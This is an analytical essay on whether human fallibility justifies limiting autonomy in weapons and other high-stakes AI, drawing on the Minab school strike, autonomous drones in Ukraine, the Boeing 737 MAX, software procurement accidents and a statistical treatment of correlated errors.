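# Human fallibility as a reason to limit autonomy in lethal and high-stakes AI

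## The argument from human error and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Governments, armies and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict such weapons, and a similar dispute now surrounds AI that drives cars, reads medical scans or advises judges. The argument from human error is that governments should limit autonomy because the people who build, deploy and command AI make mistakes, whether or not the AI has bad aims. It differs from arguments for restriction based on the risk that AI might come to pursue aims that nobody gave it.

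The argument from human error applies in full to a machine that follows a mistaken instruction exactly. It does not depend on machine misbehaviour, which means an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers or users. Popular writing often describes the worry about machines as one about "malice", which is the extreme case of misbehaviour.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

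1. People make mistakes when they build, deploy and command AI systems.
2. Autonomy lets a mistake take effect before anyone can correct it.
3. In lethal and other high-stakes settings, nobody can undo the harm that follows.
4. Therefore, governments and other institutions should limit autonomy in those settings.

Almost nobody disputes that people err. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the American policy on the subject, puts human error first in its list of what can make a weapon fail, ahead of malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys. Human error already headed the list in the 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it came out. (Coding errors are human errors too, so people account for more of the list than its wording suggests.)

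The argument depends mostly on the claim about correction, which is less secure. A person can stop a mistaken recommendation before it hurts anyone, but a system that acts by itself has no such check. This difference matters only if the person would have caught the mistake. The claim about irreversible harm is clearly true of death and partly true of wrongful imprisonment, since a court can free the prisoner but cannot give back the years. It is weaker for stock trading, where an exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade.

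The argument also has a gap. Its conclusion follows only if limiting autonomy leaves less uncorrected harm than allowing it would, and none of the three premises compares the two. Someone could accept all three and still reject the conclusion because they think limiting autonomy would leave more uncorrected harm.

The premises also do not determine how strict a limit should be. The U.S. Department of Defense wants its weapons to avoid "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But it asks only that such engagements be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. A campaigner for a ban and a Pentagon official can therefore agree about human error but disagree about what level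 of risk is acceptable.

### Whose mistakes

The debate concerns three groups of fallible people: the makers and commanders who specify a system, train it, decide where to use it and give it orders; the people it replaces, such as gunners or drivers; and the overseers who are meant to check its decisions and stop the wrong ones. A veto is an overseer's decision to block what the system proposes.

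Suppose an army replaces the sentries at the gate of a base with an autonomous gun, which an officer watching a screen can stop. The gun fires on a delivery van. An inquiry might find that the engineers never tested the gun on vans, which is a reason for stricter testing and for limits on where and when it may fire. It might find that the sentries shot at innocent drivers more often than the gun does, which is a reason to keep the gun. Or it might find that the officer saw the van, had two seconds to decide and trusted the screen. In that case the army should give the officer more time and better information, or stop counting the officer as a safeguard.

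All of this could be true of the same van, so knowing that people make mistakes settles very little until we also know which people, how often they err and who could have caught the error. The argument from human error rests on mistakes by the people who make and command AI systems, while its critics mostly point to mistakes by the people those systems replace and the people who oversee them.

A shared error is one fault that affects every copy or every use of a system at once. A badly trained automated gun, for example, misclassifies vans at every gate where the army installs it, whereas a tired sentry's mistake affects one van. Overseers can also rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in many experiments, is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Overseers with this bias let the machine's errors through, either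 by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is correct, or more reliable than one's own judgement, and it adds errors that the machine would not have made.

### Weapons that act and software that advises

The definition of an autonomous weapon at the start of this section follows the American one, though no definition has international agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The U.S. Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself for the last stretch. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a weapon that an operator sends to find and destroy any tank of that model is autonomous. Just Security's *The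 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026 that writers routinely confuse these categories.

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action, such as striking a target, which a person then accepts or rejects. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the American test for an autonomous weapon concerns what a system does, not its hardware. Software that picks targets and assigns drones to them would count as one if no person had to approve the result. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to write this into the directive, which a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave it 90 days to update. If they are right, an army could turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon by dropping the approval step, without building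 anything new.

The person's position is usually described in terms of a loop. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can stop the system, and a person out of the loop is not involved once the system is active. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish "in" from "on" by the person's causal role. They describe a person in the loop as a gate, because the process produces no decision without them, and a person on the loop as a switch, because they can redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become. The system carries on if someone on the loop falls asleep, but not if someone in the loop does.

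An autonomous weapon can still be supervised. The American definition includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapons can select and engage targets without waiting for the operator. The department calls these weapons operator-supervised and requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether operators can do that in practice depends on how fast the weapon acts and how much they can see.

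Many critics of autonomous weapons want a standard of meaningful human control. Its definitions vary, but they share the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to answer for what it does. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They describe agreement on the ideal but not on how to apply it, and they note that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and vague. The American directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a different standard because a commander can exercise judgement before a launch and have no control after it. Meaningful control is appealing partly because it would prevent a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held to account for a harm.

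### Autonomy by degree and by function

For most systems, the degree of autonomy varies by function. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop, and chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too quickly for anyone to correct it as it happens, though a person may be able to adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux suggest that as AI systems act faster and on a larger scale, people will have to exercise more of the useful control in advance.

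Weapons vary in the same way. One drone may navigate by itself but leave the choice of target to its pilot, while another locks on to a target the pilot has chosen. Weapons also differ in how large an area they may search, for how long, and for what. U.S. Department of Defense policy already reflects some of these differences. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging objects such as incoming missiles. A "limit on autonomy" can therefore restrict any one of these features without banning the weapon.

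### Present use in war

Two reports from Ukraine describe killings by weapons that chose their own targets, and each traces back to a single source. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June, relied on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* repeats his account that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front with orders, in effect, to kill whatever they found in a given area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, gives the death toll as at least two soldiers. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no video feed and no link to anyone,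 and that the company had not repeated the trial. The drones therefore sent back nothing that could confirm the deaths, and Kokhanovskyy himself sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, rightly adds "if confirmed".

The evidence for the other case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the reasons for thinking that the drone acted without an operator. It had no antenna to contact one, and it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. It also carried a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer, on which Ukrainian experts found terrain images and code showing what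 kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. Most of this evidence comes from officials and investigators in Ukraine, which is a party to the war, and the newspaper's photographs show the wreckage of other drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, attributes a similar judgement to experts.

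It is unclear how autonomous the drone was. The operators programmed it to fly to that gas station and find the propane tanks by itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also selected the station, and under the American definition the tanks at one station might count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. There is no such doubt about the 2024 test, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy says. The drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get around a building and blew up beside it; it did not mistake three people for propane tanks. Nobody could call it off without a radio link, which fits the claim about correction very well. But it is an awkward example of human error, since the operators did mean to blow up a gas station.

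The AI used in the 2026 Iran war counts as advisory software. The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help officers find targets. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's operations in the UK and Europe, called it "instrumental" to the American effort in Iran, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Mosley was judging his own company's product, and his description does not show how often officers rejected what the software proposed.

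### Beyond weapons

Much of what researchers know about people and automation comes from civilian settings, mainly driving, medicine, the courts, aviation and finance. Liu and Xu name self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance as areas where weak human control can have irreversible consequences. The systems used in these settings differ in how much they leave to people. A self-driving car resembles an autonomous weapon in that it acts by itself, at speed, among people who never agreed to the risk. A program that estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending resembles targeting software, because a judge still has to decide what to do with the estimate. Autopilots and trading programs act by themselves within bounds that people set beforehand, usually with someone watching.

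In all of these settings, the reply to the argument from human error is that the people a machine replaces also make mistakes, and so do the people who oversee it. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, limiting its autonomy will cause some of the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

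## How human mistakes enter an autonomous system

People make decisions about an AI system for years before it does anything important. They decide what it is for, choose its data, write or buy its software, test it, train its users and decide when to switch it on. An error can enter at any of these stages. People at later stages often miss it because they check the system against inherited documents, which may contain the same error.

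### The stages of error

The army wants the automated gun at the gate of a base to stop attackers, but a camera cannot detect an intention to attack. So the engineers write a rule based on something a camera can detect, such as a rule to fire at vehicles that pass the barrier without slowing down. The gun would also fire at an ambulance that hurried through. The testers will probably not discover this, because they only check that the gun follows the rule. They send remote-controlled trucks past the barrier, the gun fires, and they record a success.

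Mistakes also enter through the data. Suppose the engineers photograph vehicles at one base in summer, train the gun's software on some of the photographs, and test it on the rest. The test photographs then have the same gaps as the training ones, so the software can still get an excellent score even if it was never trained on a picture of a snow-covered van. Data also go out of date. The list of vehicles allowed through the gate was correct when a clerk typed it, but nothing on the officer's screen changes when a driver buys a new van.

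Armies buy much of their software from contractors. Officials write the requirements, sign a contract and take delivery, sometimes years later. When an autonomous gun arrives to guard a gate, for example, the sentries may know things about the gate that nobody put in the requirements, but the contractor has fulfilled the contract if the gun meets the written requirements. Two contractors can also deliver systems that each pass inspection but cannot exchange information.

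Testing also takes many trials to rule out rare errors. If the gun wrongly fired at one vehicle in every 1,000, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. An army that wants to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 flawless trials, and those trials have to resemble real use. They rarely do, because they don't include people who panic or get lost.

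The designers also make assumptions about how fast the officer at the screen reacts, what the officer knows, and which warnings the officer will notice. If these assumptions are wrong, any safety calculation that counts the officer as a safeguard is wrong too. Trials may not expose the error if the officers in them are experienced and know that something is about to happen.

Finally, a commander decides where and when to use the gun. The commander might move it from a desert outpost, where the engineers tested it, to a checkpoint in a city. Or, because an attack seems likely that night, the commander might switch it on before anyone has updated the list of vehicles. After that, only an overseer with a veto can catch the mistake.

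### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Some counts are higher, including Turse's (2026) figure of at least 175 in *Pentagon Report*.

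People approved the strike on the school, and no autonomous weapon chose the target. The missiles were Tomahawks, which American forces launch at targets that people have selected. The AI involved was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which officers used for advice on targets and, as Klare notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), on the weapons to use against them.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, although members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

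The target record relied on information that had once been accurate. The school building used to belong to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had labelled it a legitimate target for that reason, according to Just Security. Later satellite images showed that the site had changed. CNN described them in a report of 7 July, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua retold in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard. The school was also easy to find through its website, which The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

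In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to the Los Angeles Times, and adds that officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without anyone updating the database. This was a software error as well as a data error, because the analyst did the work correctly but the two systems the military had bought did not pass the result on.

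The accounts differ on how old the information was, which affects whether reviewers could have caught the mistake. CNN's sources described some of the intelligence as ten years old, while the New York Times, according to The Decoder, put the imagery at seven years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones, and reports that military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. But imagery from seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, and according to Bloomberg, a satellite image already showed bright walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings by 2018. If the reviewers had that image, they could have found the mistake without comparing it with a newer one.

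According to CNN's three sources, both of the military's target databases carried warnings that officers had to update information on Iranian targets before using it, but senior commanders disregarded the warnings to save time. Xinhua reports that, according to the sources, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and analysts at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had time to update only the most urgent ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Giving buildings a lower priority makes sense if only a target's location can go out of date, but a building's use can change too. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also says the warnings were ignored, but it relies on CNN's sources, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

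In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the Pentagon's review, citing officials involved in it, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells that account. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and none of these specialists looked at the Minab site before the strike. It is impossible to know whether a full team would have caught the mistake. With more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten people would have had to check about 100 each, though they could have started with the buildings whose records were oldest.

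The same officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, the system was poorly matched to its users, because the officers relied on a check that the company did not think it had sold them. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies. Erfan takes this as evidence of fault, but it is better evidence that the check was possible to build, since a company can add a safeguard it never promised.

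Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline makes a stronger claim than its text, which names AI as one of three failures. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in more measured terms, reporting that outdated intelligence, old imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed.

### What remains in dispute

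AI's role is the most contested point. Semafor's sources blamed people. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting targets. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a program can rank a building highly when a record lists it as a naval facility, and people can be to blame for that record. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Maven put the school on the target list or carried over an entry that officers had already made.

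Some critics point to Maven's accuracy, but officials describe a different kind of failure. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and nobody has reported that Maven mistook a school for a naval base in a photograph. Even a perfect image classifier would have prevented the strike only if someone had given it a recent image and asked it to check the record.

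Whether the strike was a mistake in the ordinary sense is also disputed. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", as Lotz (2026) recalls in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. In September the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It held that American forces had directed the strike at the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian building. The experts considered this more than negligence, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

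*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base next door. That fits the explanation that the missiles worked as intended but an outdated record mislabeled the building. The experts also say that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits that explanation less well, and the CNN and Bloomberg accounts don't mention it. Perhaps an old label and a new tip both pointed to the same building.

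The American government did not answer the mission's requests for information, so the experts had to infer what commanders knew. CNN's report makes the inference more plausible, because an officer who overrides a warning that the data are out of date knows there is a risk. If that happened, the people in charge accepted a danger they could have checked, and "human error" understates what they did. The argument from human error can include such cases, but they need a different remedy, because better information helps mainly those who did not know about the risk.

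More evidence may exist than anyone has released. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) says the military had evidence almost immediately. CNN reported on 16 July that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, carried by Egypt Independent, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in September that the full report had been almost complete for months. If CNN and Bloomberg's sources are both right, investigators nearly finished an inquiry into an intelligence failure without the usual review of the intelligence.

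### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Minab, people stood between the software and the missiles. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, software moved the aircraft's controls by itself. The pilots were on the loop, meaning their task was to correct the software if it went wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

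The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it because the new model's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. When an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In its original form, MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

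Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway tail control and respond within about four seconds, using a procedure they had already learned. On that assumption a false activation was not very dangerous, so they did not think it needed the protection, such as a second sensor, that a more dangerous fault would have required.

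The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a 2019 report on how Boeing had assessed the system's safety. Boeing had measured how quickly pilots responded in a simulator when the tail moved without warning, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would make the tail move. A real sensor failure also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings, so the pilots in the two crashes had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once, a harder problem than the one Boeing had tested.

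Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the U.S. House of Representatives. Later stages did not correct the error. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it believed pilots would not need to know about it, and the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing's own assessment. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the officials who certified the aircraft did not fully understand the change.

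On the day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flew the same plane with the same fault and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them identify the problem, and they cut the power to the tail motor. Some pilots could therefore stop MCAS some of the time, but Boeing's safety case depended on nearly all pilots being able to do so within seconds.

### How armies buy software

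Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review, winter 2024/25) that mistakes of this kind often begin with procurement. He examines how software contributes to military accidents and contrasts his explanation with two older theories. Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow in the 1980s, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack between steps. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations respond that some institutions, such as aircraft carrier crews, run dangerous systems safely through training, backup and a culture of reporting problems. Both theories concentrate on the people operating the system, while Ding looks at how the software was developed.

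Armies have traditionally bought software in a fixed sequence that engineers call the waterfall model. Officials write all the requirements, the contractor builds to them, and users get the product near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. The alternative is to release small pieces early and revise them as users complain. Ding claims that the traditional method cuts developers off from users and so produces systems that confuse their operators in a crisis.

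Ding compares the development histories behind four episodes. In one, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly registered that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so sailors who believed they were under attack had to work it out from a series of numbers on a small screen.

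In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two British airmen and an American pilot. The British inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radar were very broad, covering such missiles from around the world when they could have been limited to those Iraq might have had. In terms of the stages above, this was an error of specification, and it went unnoticed until the British jet's flight path happened to meet the criteria.

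The third episode is the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The crew had transferred steering from one touchscreen station to another without realising it and thought they had lost control of the ship. In the fourth episode, by contrast, programmers who worked closely with the Air Force's planners repaired the planning software during the 2021 airlift from Kabul.

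Ding concludes that how militaries acquire software is itself a cause of accidents, and that they could reduce the risk by involving operators early in development and continuing to revise the software. The cases make this plausible, but four are too few to show how large the effect is. The Kabul airlift differs from the accidents in too many ways for a controlled comparison, and the crews in the accidents had other problems. Investigators of the *McCain* collision, for example, also found poor training and fatigue. The study does identify a stage that is easy to overlook, because the people who wrote the requirements have usually moved on by the time an accident happens.

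### Autonomy or careless institutions

These cases are strong evidence that people put errors into complex systems and that other people fail to catch them. They are weaker evidence that autonomy is to blame, because an institution that ignores warnings, cuts the staff who check its work and buys databases that do not share data will probably be dangerous with any tool.

A 1999 airstrike comes close to showing what the human mistake at Minab could do without the software. On 7 May of that year, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. Officers had located it by a faulty method, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer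 raised doubts about the target, but they did not stop the strike. China never accepted this explanation. If it is correct, nearly everything that went wrong at Minab had already gone wrong in Belgrade 27 years earlier without any AI, and in both cases one person had noticed a problem.

On the 737 MAX, the MCAS software turned a sensor fault that pilots could normally survive into one that killed everyone aboard two planes. A false reading from the same kind of sensor on an earlier 737 would have set off alarms and confused the crew, but it would not have repeatedly pushed the nose down, as MCAS did. Boeing was careless, but the same carelessness in an aircraft without MCAS would have done much less harm.

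Ding's cases fall mostly on the institutional side. Sailors on the *Vincennes* misread a correct measurement, and the *McCain*'s touchscreens were not autonomous. The Patriot is nearer to an autonomous weapon. Its software classified the targets, crews had very little time to question the classifications, and a later Pentagon panel criticised how heavily the system relied on automation. With a slower system, someone might have noticed that the supposed missile was a jet returning to base.

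Accident reports are also a selective sample. Investigators write long reports about disasters and almost none about the days when a sloppy organisation used an automated system and nothing happened, or when a careful one prevented an accident. Researchers can use these reports to trace how errors move through a system, but not to estimate how often they occur, with or without autonomy.

The institutional explanation answers the argument from human error only if institutions are easier to fix than autonomy is to limit. People who offer it as an answer say governments should fix the institution and leave the technology alone. But the Pentagon dismissed most of its specialists in preventing civilian harm shortly before a war. A government deciding how much autonomy to allow has to consider how its armed forces will perform when things go wrong, under leaders who have not yet taken office.

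But Minab is weak evidence that keeping a person in the loop would help. The American military fired despite having people who could have refused, a note from an analyst who had seen the problem, and warnings in both databases. An autonomous weapon with the same target record would presumably have struck the same building.

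## How autonomy can multiply a single mistake

People working from a wrong record destroyed one school at Minab, and an autonomous weapon with the same record would have done the same. Autonomy adds to the harm only if the machine does more damage by acting without human approval. This can happen in three ways. A machine can act so fast that it does harm before people can correct the mistake. Many copies of it can act on the same fault at once. Removing approval also removes the pause before each action, when a person might notice that something is wrong.

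Suppose an army installs its automated gun at 50 gates, and the software mistakes delivery vans for attackers. If two vans an hour reach each gate, the guns fire on 100 vans an hour. They fire on about five vans if an officer notices and shuts down every gun within three minutes, and on 100 if that takes an hour. The total is the number of guns, times the vans each one fires on per hour, times the hours until somebody stops them, so doubling all three numbers multiplies the harm by eight.

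Software can multiply a mistake without malfunctioning. *Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a 2021 opinion piece in Common Dreams, compares human error to mailing a letter and algorithmic error to tweeting. It cites, among other examples, a neural network designed for Pittsburgh hospitals that treated asthma as lowering the risk for pneumonia patients, because doctors had given asthmatic patients more intensive care and fewer of them died. Every hospital that relied on such a program would get the same bad advice, even though the software worked as built.

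### The mathematics of shared error

Suppose a weapon carries out n engagements, each with a probability p of hitting the wrong target. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are connected. A connection between them changes the variance, which measures how far the total tends to fall from that average:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between any two errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent, and 1 when either every engagement goes wrong or none does. The formula adds n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of rp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair of engagements. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in errors.

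With 1,000 engagements and an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of errors is always 10, but the standard deviation depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

If the errors are independent, a campaign of 1,000 engagements will usually have between 4 and 16 errors, and the chance of more than 50 is less than one in a trillion. If the correlation between errors is 1, 99 campaigns in 100 have no errors, and in the remaining one all 1,000 engagements go wrong. A correlation of 0.1 could come from a fault that stays dormant in about ten campaigns out of eleven and causes about 110 errors in the eleventh.

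All of these weapons are 99 per cent accurate on average, so a buyer cannot tell them apart by that figure alone. Ordinary testing may not help much either. If r is 0.1, 1,000 trials under shared conditions give about as much information about the average error rate as ten independent trials. The previous section's calculation, in which about 3,000 flawless trials gave 95 per cent confidence, also assumed independent errors, so it is too optimistic for a weapon whose errors are shared.

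The spread matters if 1,000 errors at once do more than 1,000 times the harm of one error. A government might be able to apologise for one mistaken attack on a neighbour's patrol, but a hundred such attacks in an hour could start a war. A company can survive many small losses, but perhaps not one that exceeds its capital. Someone who cares only about the expected number of wrongful deaths, however, has no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

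The formula also assumes that all n engagements take place. Losing the ability to stop the weapon after its first error does the most harm when errors are correlated, because the first error is then a warning about the rest. With r at 1, stopping after the first error cuts the expected number of errors from 10 to 0.01, since there is a one in 100 chance of a single error.

### Scharre's argument from operational risk

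Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argues for caution in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions, then asks how much damage it could do once it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. He calls this the weapon's damage potential. It depends on what the weapon fires, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long correction takes.

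Scharre supposes that several weapons that attack radars all use the same faulty targeting software, and shows that the possible damage depends on how much autonomy each weapon has. The HARM, a missile that an aircrew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit a wrong target only if one is within its narrow view during that time. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into the radar it finds, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, although it can still destroy only one. A reusable autonomous drone, hypothetical when Scharre wrote, might search for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone had to radio for approval before each attack, its controller could stop it after the first mistake.

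The controller in this example may not prevent the first mistake. Scharre admits that people in the loop often notice a failure only after it happens, and he values them mainly because they can prevent the next one. He also argues that people make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same one, whereas a software flaw in one weapon is probably in every weapon of that type.

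Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), compares a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, and argues that the autonomous weapon would be worse because it would aim. A machine gun has a small metal part, the sear, that stops the firing mechanism when the gunner releases the trigger. If the sear wears out, the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or someone breaks the belt that feeds it. At Scharre's outpost in Afghanistan, a gun kept firing after a soldier tried to take it apart while it was loaded, but nobody died. In South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned on a firing range and killed nine soldiers.

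The comparison with a runaway gun is accurate about how hard the weapon is to stop but misleading about how often it fires. A runaway gun keeps firing no matter what is in front of it, while a weapon with faulty recognition software fires only when something looks like a target. On empty sea it might do no harm for days, but on a busy road it could be much deadlier than a runaway gun.

Damage potential also leaves out how likely a failure is. Scharre includes probability in his definition of risk, but he doubts that anyone can estimate it well for a rare accident. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Even a good estimate can mislead, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft sounds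 small but would produce hundreds of attacks over several million encounters. Scharre concludes that the military need for an autonomous weapon must be "quite high" to justify the risk, but he does not rule out that it could be.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Scharre's idea that some failures are inevitable comes from normal accident theory, which Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a complex system, parts with no obvious connection can affect each other, so small failures combine in ways nobody planned for. If the system is also tightly coupled, with "no slack or buffer or give" between steps, the combined failure can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

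Scharre's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

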